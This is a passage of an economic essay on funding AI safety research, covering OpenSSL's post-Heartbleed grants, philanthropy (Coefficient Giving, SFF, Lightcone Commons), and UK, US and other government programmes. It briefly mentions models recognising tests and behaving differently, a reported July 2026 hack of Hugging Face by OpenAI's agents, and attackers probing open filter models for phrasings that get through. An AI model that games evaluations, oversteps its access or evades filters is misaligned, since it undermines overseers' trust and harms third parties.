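| Automated tests of the code | 42 | 152 by 2019 |
| Security flaws reported per year | 4 | 30 in 2014–16, then 7 |
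| Average severity of flaws, out of 10 | 5.6 | 5.3 in 2014–16, then 4.2 |

The jump in reported flaws was a good sign. Only five of the 91 reported from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed, so developers were mostly finding and fixing old mistakes. Walden concludes that a low number of reported flaws may mean only that nobody is looking. Most of the improvements lasted at least until the end of 2019.

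Money was not the only cause, since Heartbleed also brought publicity, volunteers and reforms to how the project worked. Separate donations paid for two of the four developers. Walden studied only one project, so the results cannot show how much a grant would achieve for neglected software without recent publicity.

The grant was also temporary. OpenSSL (2023) describes CII's money as a short-term measure and sponsorship as too small and unstable to hire people with. Since 2020, its main income has come from support contracts. It had just over 70 in 2023, enough to pay eight full-time consultants. Customers buy technical help, fixes for outdated versions and the use of a security certificate that some of them need. OpenSSL can withhold all of these from people who don't pay, while the software itself stays free. Testing toolkits might raise money in the same way, but a small research group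 with no budget for support would still depend on someone else's subsidy.

In August 2020 the Linux Foundation and its partners merged CII and two similar efforts into the Open Source Security Foundation (Linux Foundation, *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)*, 2021). A related programme, Alpha-Omega, has made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced another $12.5 million for both, from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (Linux Foundation, 2026).

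AI has increased the need for this money because it finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* forecasts about 100,000 published software vulnerabilities in 2026, and the count at the end of October was 125% higher than a year earlier. AI coding tools also give maintainers more changes to review, according to Zorz's *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (2026). Linux kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman said that "Grant funding alone is not going to help solve the problem".

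Since May 2026, Alpha-Omega has been paying for security engineers to work inside major open projects, according to its *SEIRs*. Athena, a coalition of two dozen companies, combines duplicate reports before passing them on and has written more than 2,000 fixes, according to SC Media's *New coalition aims to streamline open source bug fixes* (2026). A fixed yearly grant for a safety tool could also fall behind its maintainers' workload if AI makes it easier to send them reports and proposed changes.

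### Putting a value on free software

In 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated the value of widely used open-source software. They first estimated that writing it once would cost $4.15 billion. To get this figure, they used a standard formula to convert the amount of code into programmers' time, then priced that time using wages from 30 countries.

They then supposed that open software did not exist and every company had to write its own copy of each package it used. They multiplied each package's cost by its number of users and got $8.8 trillion, more than 2,000 times the earlier figure. The Decoder's *Study* also reports their finding that 5% of the developers, about 3,000 people, created 96% of this value. If so, a funder could protect most of that value by supporting a fairly small number of people.

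*Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (Whitacre, 2024) objects that companies would not write everything themselves, because other firms would sell it to them. In the appendix to *The Value of Open Source Software*, which covers the case where one firm rewrites the software and charges for it, the estimate is only $177 million. That seems too low, since a firm that earned $177 million in total would never recover the $4.15 billion cost of rewriting the software. But the $8.8 trillion estimate is surely too high, because many companies would buy a substitute or do without.

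The method also leaves out operating systems and the harm that good software prevents, such as the damage from another Heartbleed. The $4.15 billion covers the cost of writing the software but not the yearly cost of maintaining it.

The ratio of 2,000 depends on the number of users, so it would not carry over to AI safety tools. For a testing toolkit with thirty users, the method would put the value at thirty times the cost of writing it. Even that would support a subsidy, and it would leave out the benefit to people who avoid harm because a model was better tested.

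### Capture, staleness and misuse

A company that sponsors a testing tool could steer it towards dangers that its own models avoid, or neglect features that its rivals need. Government sponsorship has risks too, since AISI's budget limits left Inspect Evals short of staff. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research lists drawbacks of giving up its own software, including the risk that outside maintainers might not prioritise the features it needs.

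Anthropic gave Petri to a non-profit so that people would see its results as neutral. That helps less if the company remains the main funder, so a tool is safer with several funders. Users of open software can also copy the code and develop it separately, as Google and the OpenBSD project each did with OpenSSL after Heartbleed. Few small organisations could afford to do that, and each new version needs its own maintainers.

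Abbas and colleagues add that if everyone uses one collection of tests, everyone inherits its mistakes and blind spots. But thirty teams writing the same test separately would also make mistakes, and fewer people would check each version.

Safety tests also become outdated faster than encryption software. Questions leak into training data, so a model may already have seen the answers. Models can also recognise a test and may then behave differently. Three months after Petri's release, Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder to recognise. A later add-on runs the tests with the instructions and software used with the model in practice.

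A one-off grant for a test may therefore buy something useful for only a year or two. That is a reason both to pay for upkeep and to let old tests lapse. A toolkit like Inspect should last longer than any test that runs on it, so it makes more sense to fund the toolkit on a long contract and the tests for shorter periods.

Attackers can download open tools too. Someone with a copy of a filter model can try thousands of phrasings until one gets through, without a company noticing and closing their account. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that testing software could help someone train a model for harmful tasks.

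A tool can be public while some of what goes with it stays private. A service can use gpt-oss-safeguard with secret rules and add other checks behind it. Test designers can hold back some of their questions, although Abbas and colleagues found no standard way to share private questions without risking leaks.

Defenders can study open tools too, but someone has to pay them to do it. OpenSSL's code was open for more than fifteen years before the Heartbleed bug was disclosed, yet 62% of the flaws reported by the end of 2019 became known only afterwards, once the project had more people and money.

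## Funding by foundations and wealthy donors

Donors gave Inspect Evals $50,000, and others fund entire research organisations that have no customers. A company will fund a project only if the share of the benefit it captures covers the cost. A donor who wants to prevent harm to anyone can count the whole benefit, and so can fund work that would never earn back its cost. But donors also have limited budgets, and a safety project has to look better than other uses of the money, such as buying mosquito nets.

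Donors can also decide quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a $10 million grant to help Jacob Tsimerman, a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved it 12 days after the first conversation. A typical Coefficient grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

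Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, considers AI safety a natural job for philanthropy because governments move more slowly and companies should not regulate themselves. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, he gave the example of the non-profit Redwood Research, which he said would not exist without donations. OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse a breach in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face. Berger added that government AI institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and that regulators could later hire the experts whom donors now support.

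Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, is warier of spending that needs no political agreement. In a July 2026 debate with Berger, published as Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, he called large-scale philanthropy an exercise of power that taxpayers subsidise through donors' tax deductions. He wants donors to pay for long experiments and then ask elected governments to expand the ones that work. Berger replied that some of the people who most need help have no vote where the money is. Poor people abroad cannot ask the US Congress for a malaria vaccine. AI safety raises a similar problem, because an accident could harm people in countries that have no frontier developer to regulate.

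### Donors who wait for one another

Foundations are voluntary contributors, so they can free-ride as companies do. Suppose two foundations each think the best use of their next $2 million is to fund a safety laboratory that needs that amount. If one of them pays, the other gets the laboratory it wanted and still has $2 million for its second choice. Both have a reason to wait, and the laboratory may close in the meantime. If one does pay, its grant may only replace money the other would have given, as the neutrality theorem predicts.

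A single very large donor has less reason to wait for others to give, because it knows that nobody else can pay for the biggest projects. Smaller donors may then assume that any good project is already funded.

Expected future donations can instead make donors give sooner. Coefficient raised its 2026 budget for charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving (2026) called this a "one-off surge" and gave growing expectations of future giving as the main reason. If other donors will fill the best funding gaps in a few years, money saved until then will do less good. Berger also advises anyone with cash available now to give it sooner.

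### Large grants: Resolution

Besides considering applications, Coefficient's grantmakers look for promising groups, press the ones they trust to make bigger plans, and help start organisations they think should exist. Coefficient gave Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, $68 million over three years, more than double what it had given the group over the previous four years.

The largest of these grants went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that plans to use AI to speed up theoretical and experimental research on alignment. In July 2026 Coefficient awarded it $160 million, almost as much as the $168 million it had committed in 2024 to all its AI safety, security and field-building work. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is guaranteed, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how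 much computing power the work needs. The conditions protect Coefficient if the new organisation cannot find enough good researchers to spend the money on.

Coefficient's grant process with Resolution took six weeks from the first conversation. Resolution will spend a small part of the guaranteed money on other people's alignment research and on shared tools it relies on, which is one way to fund upkeep that no single user would pay for. It plans to pay well above non-profit and academic norms, but not to match the equity that leading AI companies offer. Neither Coefficient nor Resolution mentions a duty to publish in announcing the grant, but a research non-profit has less reason than a company to hide its results.

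Berger calls this approach "hits-based giving". As in venture capital, perhaps 1% of the grants might produce the whole portfolio's value. The approach suits a search for a breakthrough, where one success is enough. It also makes a funder hard to judge, because good and bad strategies can both produce a long run of failures.

### A call for founders: Project Tailwind

Coefficient Giving can support only organisations that someone is willing to start. In September 2026 it launched *Project Tailwind*, a public call for people to found AI safety initiatives and pursue "social good that the markets won't provide on their own". It is also sending out talent scouts and offering a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder.

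An engineer at an AI company with an idea for a group that would audit AI agents could ask Coefficient Giving for $1 million to spend a year testing the idea and building a team. If it looked promising after three months, she could apply immediately for the next stage, which offers $2 million to $20 million over 18 to 36 months. The largest grants start at $20 million and can exceed $200 million. According to the funder's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a strong candidate submits a proposal, has a short pitch meeting, and should get a decision soon afterwards.

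Coefficient's call for applications resembles a start-up investor's, but a start-up can tell from its sales whether customers want its product. Coefficient warns applicants that they may spend years working towards an outcome that is "nearly impossible to measure", the avoidance of a catastrophe. It will consider for-profit companies only if they are public-benefit corporations, whose legal purpose includes more than profit. It does not promise to answer every applicant, and its systems filter out submissions that seem to be written by AI.

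### Panels of recommenders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has several "recommenders" help decide how to allocate money from its main donor, Jaan Tallinn. For every application they support, each recommender estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at different grant sizes. Tallinn makes similar estimates for the recommenders themselves. Software then simulates how the money would flow, and the recommenders discuss the results and revise their estimates.

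In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders recommended $34.33 million in grants, although the fund had expected to distribute between $10 million and $20 million, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). The process allows a few recommenders to secure a large grant for an organisation that others barely support. The six recommenders on the main panel recommended a total of only $12,000 for the research organisation Principles of Intelligence, but three on a panel concerned with freedom recommended just over $1 million. A committee that needed a majority would probably have turned it down.

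Nearly all of that award, $994,000, was a matching pledge, which Tallinn pays only as other donors contribute. Matching pledges made up more than a quarter of the round's money. If Tallinn matches one for one, an outside donor's $1,000 brings the organisation $2,000, so the donor has less reason to wait for him to pay for everything. This incentive is real only if he would otherwise keep the money, because if he would give it anyway, the match changes only what other donors believe.

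The Survival and Flourishing Fund says its grant rounds take six to eight months, so trusted individuals can approve smaller "speculation grants" that usually arrive within a month. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who has served on the fund's panel four times, reported more than 200 applications in the 2026 round and an expected workload of 30 hours, which would allow about nine minutes per application if no time went to discussion. He writes in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that the process "was clearly breaking down", though he remains positive about it overall.

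Lightcone Commons, which Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, opens a similar method to any number of donors. Habryka (2026) expected funders to distribute $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with a new round every three months. Evaluators can keep to subjects they know. Donors can follow one or more evaluators, choose projects themselves, or withdraw before the round ends.

The rule for sharing costs addresses the waiting problem. Suppose one donor with a budget of $2 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and another with a budget of $1 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets, and the second donor pays the remaining $50,000 alone.

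| | First donor pays | Second donor pays | Project receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both state their true wishes | $66,667 | $83,333 | $150,000 |
| First donor pretends not to care | $0 | $150,000 | $150,000 |

The first donor saves $66,667 by hiding its interest, and the project loses nothing. Samuelson pointed out this incentive. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who exploited the system would be easy to spot, which is plausible among a few donors who read one another's priorities but less so among hundreds.

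Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, and the platform charges another 3%. An evaluator who directs $5 million earns $100,000, whether or not the grants do any good. The fee could attract skilled evaluators, but it also rewards those who are good at winning donors' confidence.

### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has promised to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, Reich said in the July debate. Only part of that is for safety research. Of the foundation's three initial programmes, AI Resilience is the closest to safety. It supports "practical technical solutions" for reducing AI's risks and increasing its benefits, according to the foundation's website.

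Its health programme applies the public-goods argument most explicitly. In *Public Data for Health*, Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million for scientific datasets that will be broadly available to researchers. They explain that some valuable datasets may never exist because no single institution has enough incentive or capacity to pay for them. The same reasoning would support open datasets for testing AI models.

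Another fund gave $50 million to 163 American community organisations, an average of about $307,000 each. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) describes these grants as unrestricted, with recipients free to use any company's AI tools or none. Safety researchers would need a stronger guarantee, because their findings might embarrass OpenAI. They would have to be free to test its models and publish the results without asking the foundation.

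OpenAI is also giving $7.5 million for independent alignment research, as described in its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. The money goes through a fund that the UK's AISI created, so the company does not choose the projects alone.

### Reliance on a few donors

Coefficient accounts for about 72% of the 2025 donations on Manifund's list and about 54% of those expected in 2026. Most of the $7 billion it has given to all causes since 2011 came from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Its other donors are becoming more important. Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026), a research centre on philanthropy, that they provided over $200 million in 2025. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, put Coefficient's total for the year at over $1 billion, so the other donors' share was about a fifth.

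Splitting decisions among more institutions does not always bring in more donors. Tallinn and Moskovitz were two of the biggest funders of Lightcone Commons' first round. A researcher whom Coefficient turns down benefits from having different judges to apply to at Lightcone Commons, but a change in either man's priorities would still affect much of the field. Concentrated funding also makes criticism awkward. Even the magazine that hosted Reich's debate with Berger receives money from Coefficient, as its editors disclosed.

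Some organisations have reduced the risk of relying on a single funder. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters of the non-profit, including Coefficient, SFF and the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund. FAR.AI expects this variety to protect its independence and help it survive changes in funding. Resolution will begin with Coefficient as its only funder and hopes to find others once it has results.

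### Forty billion dollars a year

Fortunes made at AI companies could soon make donations much larger. Berger's figure of about $40 billion a year covers all causes, from global health to the arts. It builds on an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion of philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10% of about $400 billion each year, they would give $40 billion, four to five times what the Gates Foundation spends. That would still add less than 10% to American charitable giving.

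The assets and the spending rate are both uncertain, as Berger stresses. The assets depend on the value of two companies, and 10% a year is a fast rate of spending. American private foundations have to pay out only 5% a year, and at that rate the total would be $20 billion. Reich noted that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% to 1.5% a year, and at 1.5% the total would be $6 billion.

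Donor-advised funds, accounts that give donors an immediate tax deduction and let them choose charities later, could matter a great deal. Reich calls these funds "a scandal" because they have no minimum annual payout and their managers earn fees on money that stays in the accounts. Berger is less worried because he understands that they pay out about 20% a year on average. Reich replies that the industry does not publish figures for each fund, so an average can hide accounts that pay out nothing for years.

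Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The company had already pledged 5% of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. At that valuation, the 5% would be worth about $75 billion. Non-profits are preparing to expand, but until the founders sell or donate their shares, the listing only gives the pledges a market price. AI safety will also compete with the new donors' other causes.

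### Scrutiny paid for by AI fortunes

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, warns that independent scrutiny of leading AI companies is "becoming a derivative" of those companies' valuations. If their share prices collapsed, the budgets of the people checking them could collapse too, while millions of customers kept using their models.

Share ownership could also influence what donors choose to fund. Suppose a donor with $1 billion of shares in an AI company pays for research that finds a serious flaw in the company's models, and the share price falls by 2% as a result. The donor loses $20 million, however small the grant was. Even a donor who intends to give everything away would have $20 million less for other causes.

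Berger rejects the description of Coefficient as "the Anthropic Foundation" and says it has less personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders. Redwood's history gives him some support, because a fortune made largely at Facebook was funding Redwood long before the AI companies planned to go public. His defence will weaken if Anthropic's staff become major donors to Coefficient, which Smith describes as a favourite of the company's executives.

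Relying on donors whose wealth comes from AI companies has drawbacks, but so do the alternatives. A company that pays for its own scrutiny has a more direct conflict of interest than a former employee who does, and governments have been slow to fund the work. Donations that rise with AI companies' value may also arrive when more people are using the technology and the need for scrutiny is greater, but they could fall if the companies lose value. Donors could reduce this risk by selling shares early and committing money for several years. They could reduce conflicts of interest by letting people with no stake in the companies choose the grants.

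### Money, people or projects

With so much money on the way, funders disagree about what is now scarcest. Coefficient Giving wrote in September 2026 that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and Project Tailwind's organisers call talent "the bottleneck". The same month, Coefficient's global health team asked in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) whether there would be enough concrete, fundable plans, and leaders ready to carry them out.

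Mowshowitz saw a shortage of money. He would have been happy for his choices in SFF's 2026 round to receive "vastly more" than it had to give. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, pointed to a shortage of grantmakers, estimating that only 30 to 60 people in the world make AI safety grants.

A shortage of grantmakers could explain why the other accounts conflict. If investigating a $50,000 grant takes a tenth as much work as investigating a $50 million one, it uses a hundred times as much staff time per dollar. A large funder with too few staff will sensibly concentrate on large grants, and Coefficient expects to keep turning down even good proposals to focus on its most important ones. Small projects such as Inspect Evals can then run short of money while the biggest funder struggles to hire.

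More grantmakers would not produce more researchers, at least at first. Higher salaries can attract people from AI companies, and Coefficient thinks many of those companies' staff could do more good by starting their own projects. But if a non-profit spends $1 million hiring someone from a company's safety team, the number of safety researchers stays the same, though the recruit can now study problems that earn the company nothing and publish the results. The grant adds more to safety research if the recruit previously worked on making models more capable.

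## Government grants and public research institutes

People who benefit from safety research can choose not to donate and leave others to pay for it, but they cannot opt out of the taxes that fund government grants. For example, if twenty households each value a £300 street lamp at £40, none would buy it alone. If the council charges each household £15, it can buy the lamp and leave each household £25 better off.

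General taxes fall mostly on people who give nothing to AI safety and so have no donations to reduce. Companies may still cut their own safety budgets when a government pays for work they would have funded.

Taxes impose an extra cost on the economy because people may work or invest less when the state takes a larger share. Suppose that raising £1 costs the economy £1.25. A £300 lamp then costs £375. The first lamp is still worth buying because residents value it at £800, but the second is not, because they value it at £300.

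Public funding for AI safety research has been small. The £27 million Alignment Project would have cost about 40p per UK resident if British taxpayers had paid for all of it.

### Hiring researchers or paying outsiders

A government can employ safety researchers itself or give grants to universities and non-profits. The UK's AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does both and has recruited more than 100 technical staff.

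In an in-house project, the AI Security Institute measured how far the best downloadable models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks. It found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Regulators and companies that defend networks everywhere can use that result, but no single developer would gain much by paying for it.

An institute can also keep dangerous findings confidential, test models before their release and maintain shared software such as Inspect for years. But it is one organisation with one set of priorities, and its access to unreleased models depends partly on companies' voluntary cooperation, such as a research agreement with Google DeepMind.

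Grants spread money across many teams with different ideas, which suits problems that nobody yet knows how to solve. AISI's first grant scheme supported 20 projects on risks to society's infrastructure, such as hospitals and energy grids. Its Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 for work on AI security.

Applicants to the Challenge Fund must propose research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*. This is a direct test for crowding out, but it is hard to enforce because every applicant has a reason to say they meet it. Limiting the fund to academic institutions and non-profits probably does more to keep out work that a company would have paid for.

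### The Alignment Project

The largest grant programme of the AI Security Institute (AISI) funds alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as people intend. It opened on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million (AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides the work into two problems: how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries, and how to build systems that don't try.

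The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 800 applications for alignment research funding from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers. In February 2026 it announced 60 winners in eight countries. By then other funders had added £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000.

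Public bodies from three countries contributed, including UK Research and Innovation, the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes, and the Canadian research organisation CIFAR. Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI also contributed, as did philanthropic and venture funders such as Schmidt Sciences and Halcyon Futures. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Winners can also receive cloud computing, advice from AISI's researchers and, for commercial ideas, private investment.

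Because AISI runs the competition, the results are more credible than if a company had picked the winners. The companies' money may not add to total research, since they could have spent it on their own safety teams.

Three of the funded projects show how differently the case for subsidy applies:

- LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. They communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
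- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. One of their questions is what an AI system should remember and what it should deliberately forget.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution. This could make it easier to predict what kind of model a training run will produce.

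The economic theory has no obvious buyer, so it is a good candidate for public money. The case for subsidising the training method is less clear, because the researchers will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance, and companies would pay for that.

Bengio also sits on the project's AI Security Institute advisory board. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but matter more when the funding is public.

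The government said in February that a second round would open in the summer, but it did not. Applications remain closed, and the AI Security Institute is now "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, though it expects to offer other academic grants. It is too early to judge the first round, because by December 2026 less than ten months had passed since the announcement, a short time for theoretical research.

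### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

The UK also funds safety research through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs ambitious projects that may fail. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme supports the search for mathematical guarantees of safety, which companies seem unlikely to fund.

If an AI system were to control part of an electricity grid, engineers would first write a mathematical model of the grid and then a precise statement of what must never happen, such as an overload. The AI would have to supply a proof that its controls prevent these events in the model. A simple program could check the proof even if nobody trusted the AI. Because the guarantee depends on how accurately the model describes the grid, much of the early money went to researchers who design languages for describing uncertain, complicated systems.

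Several of those theory projects have closed, while others continue. The programme now aims to use "fleets of AI agents" to model and verify critical systems, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, and it is accepting proposals on cybersecurity. That work may have paying customers, because a grid operator benefits from software that attackers can't break. Public funding is easier to justify for the shared languages and proof checkers, which any company could use.

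ARIA also contributes to the Alignment Project, so adding the £59 million to the £27 million could count some money twice.

### The United States, Canada and the European Union

| Programme | Amount | Period | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK-led Alignment Project | Over £27 million, partly private | First round, 2025–26 | 60 outside projects |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Whole programme | Mathematical safety guarantees |
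| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million | Fiscal year 2026 | In-house testing and standards |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million | Five years from 2024 | In-house work and outside research |
| European Commission tender | About €9 million | Announced in 2025 | Technical help in enforcing the AI Act |

These amounts cover different periods and kinds of work, so the table gives only a sense of scale. The European money, for example, pays for tests and advice for the officials who supervise AI companies. The American centre's $10 million comes to about three cents per US resident and is one-sixteenth of the grant that Coefficient Giving awarded to Resolution.

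The US centre belongs to the standards agency NIST and was called the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. On 25 June 2026, the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to give it a permanent basis in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and offered an amendment proposing $100 million, which he then withdrew. He admitted that nobody yet knew how much money the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's text, published by the House Science Committee (2026), would allow the Commerce Department to study the centre's funding needs and advise Congress.

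In the United States, one law authorises a programme to spend up to some amount, and a separate appropriations law sets how much it gets each year. The centre could therefore have a permanent legal basis and still receive very little.

The same committee voted 29–0 to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives academics access to computing and data, and Obernolte worried that without it only large companies could do advanced research. MacKenzie reported in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the House had approved $30 million for it. The resource is open to everyone who studies AI, not just safety researchers.

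Funding labels can overstate how much money goes to safety. *NIST Secures $55 Million for AI Standards and Safety Research* (Almeida, 2026) combines the centre's $10 million with $45 million for NIST's other AI programmes. Some of the $45 million may pay for useful measurement, but general AI research is not safety research. A clearer example of safety funding is the $10.9 million that the National Science Foundation awarded in 2023 for research on safe machine learning, in partnership with the foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

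Other proposals in Congress would support parts of the field. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), a Senate bill, concerns standards and tools for evaluating AI. *The Great American AI Act*, a discussion draft that Obernolte prepared with the Democrat Lori Trahan, provides for AI testing sites, research competitions and international cooperation on standards. It also has a section on support for people who maintain critical open-source software. OpenSSL lacked that kind of maintenance before the Heartbleed bug.

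The wider budget is less encouraging. In July, the White House's senior science adviser said that total federal research funding would fall in 2027, even as the government put $5 billion into using AI for science (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The Senate's spending bill would provide $8.8 billion for the National Science Foundation and $1.1 billion for NIST (Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*). House Appropriations Committee Democrats, who oppose the House version, say it would cut billions from those two agencies and NASA (*FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*).

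### Does public money replace private research?

In the five-firm example, a small outside grant added nothing because the firms cut their own spending by the same amount. Studies of other industries have found that, on average, company spending rises with government funding. This is weak evidence that grants cause companies to spend more, because governments tend to fund promising fields, where companies invest anyway.

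*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) uses the funding rules of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate how public research money affects private patenting. The NIH receives its money by disease, but its review committees rank proposals by scientific field. Whether a proposal near the cut-off succeeds depends partly on which others its committee happened to see and on how much money that disease has that year. As a result, some lines of research get more money than similar ones by luck.

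Azoulay and colleagues compared how many patents drug and biotechnology companies later obtained in the lucky areas and in the others. An extra $10 million led to between two and three more patents. They counted all patents on closely related science, including those that did not build on the funded work, so the figure is net of any research that companies dropped. About half of the resulting patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was meant for, much as Nelson would have predicted.

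The finding applies best to basic research that might eventually improve a product. A drug company takes up an NIH discovery because it can patent and sell a medicine. Learning from human feedback followed a similar path, from a public paper to heavy private investment. Research that protects bystanders yields no comparable product, so a public grant for it is unlikely to attract much company money or displace any. Most AI safety research is not patented, so patent counts do not measure its benefits.

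In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) studied defence research spending in industries across OECD countries and in companies in France. Military research budgets rise and fall largely with wars and politics, and the money always goes disproportionately to certain industries, such as aerospace. The economists used these swings to predict how much public money each industry would receive for reasons unrelated to its commercial prospects.

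The 2019 working paper "The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that 10% more public research money led companies to spend 4.3% more of their own. Most of the increase paid for additional researchers, not higher salaries. Private research in the same industry also rose in other countries.

The effect in pounds depends on how much the government and companies already spend. If each spends £100 million, another £10 million of public money brings in about £4.3 million from companies. If companies instead spend £1 billion, the same formula gives £43 million. The formula comes from industries where governments were major funders, so the second calculation is not a sound estimate for AI safety, where public budgets are tiny compared with those of developers.

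Defence ministries also buy what their research produces, so a company that adds its own money to a military aircraft project can hope for a contract to build the aircraft. AISI does not buy chatbots, so its grants give developers no such reason to add their own money. The evidence on pay is more reassuring for AI safety, though experienced safety researchers are probably scarcer than engineers were in most of the industries studied.

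Together, the two studies suggest that public research money does not usually replace private money pound for pound. There is no comparable evidence for safety topics that companies already fund.

### Free-riding between states

A government can tax its residents to fund safety research, but people in other countries benefit too. British taxpayers helped to fund the Alignment Project's researchers at Yale, MIT and Stanford, and an American company can use whatever they discover. That may still be a good use of British money, since a breakthrough protects Britain wherever it happens. For the same reason, though, each government may leave the funding to others.

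Suppose a research programme costs $200 million a year and is worth $500 million to the world. The country that benefits most receives $150 million of that, and a smaller one receives $15 million. Neither would pay for the programme alone. If every country paid 40 cents for each dollar of benefit, the programme would be fully funded, with the large country paying $60 million and the small one $6 million. The small country would gain $9 million, but it would gain $15 million if it refused to pay and the others funded the programme anyway.

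If the programme cost only $100 million, the large country would gain $50 million even after paying for everything. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for countries with enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. They think great powers might contribute to AI safety in this way, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve themselves. However, powers acting separately could also provoke one another to race.

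Blomquist and colleagues describe a prisoner's dilemma between rival states. Each would be better off if all put safety first, but each fears that its rivals will instead put their resources into weapons or economic advantage. Countries with advanced AI that are outside these rivalries could act as "safety entrepreneurs". The Alignment Project partly fits that description, since its public funders are British, Canadian and Australian, and neither the American nor the Chinese government contributes.

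Climate negotiations suggest one way for countries to share the cost of AI safety research. Poorer countries feared that limits on emissions would hold back their industries, so the UN climate convention adopted the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries have duties but richer ones have heavier duties. For AI, dividing the cost by responsibility would leave most of it to countries that host frontier developers, while dividing it by benefit would spread it more widely, because an accident could harm people anywhere.

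During the Covid-19 pandemic, countries supplied too few critical medical goods and distributed vaccines unequally. AI safety methods could also be undersupplied and unequally distributed if governments paid for their discovery but not their use. Disease control depends on surveillance in every country, because an outbreak can start anywhere. By the same logic, Blomquist and colleagues suggest basic safety capacity and monitoring wherever people develop or deploy AI. This gives rich countries a selfish reason to pay for testing in poor ones.

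Some proponents of treating AI safety as a public good acknowledge that calling it a responsibility of all humanity may let the few companies and states that create most of the risk avoid blame. Governments also dislike giving up control to international bodies, and it is hard to check whether governments have kept their promises. A government may refuse to share safety research with a military rival if the research also makes AI more capable. Developing countries may see safety rules as a new barrier to growth.

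One worry is that developers may do less safety research if governments expect them to bear the costs and make the findings free for everyone. An unfunded duty to share findings makes this problem worse, but a grant that pays for the work in return for publication avoids it.

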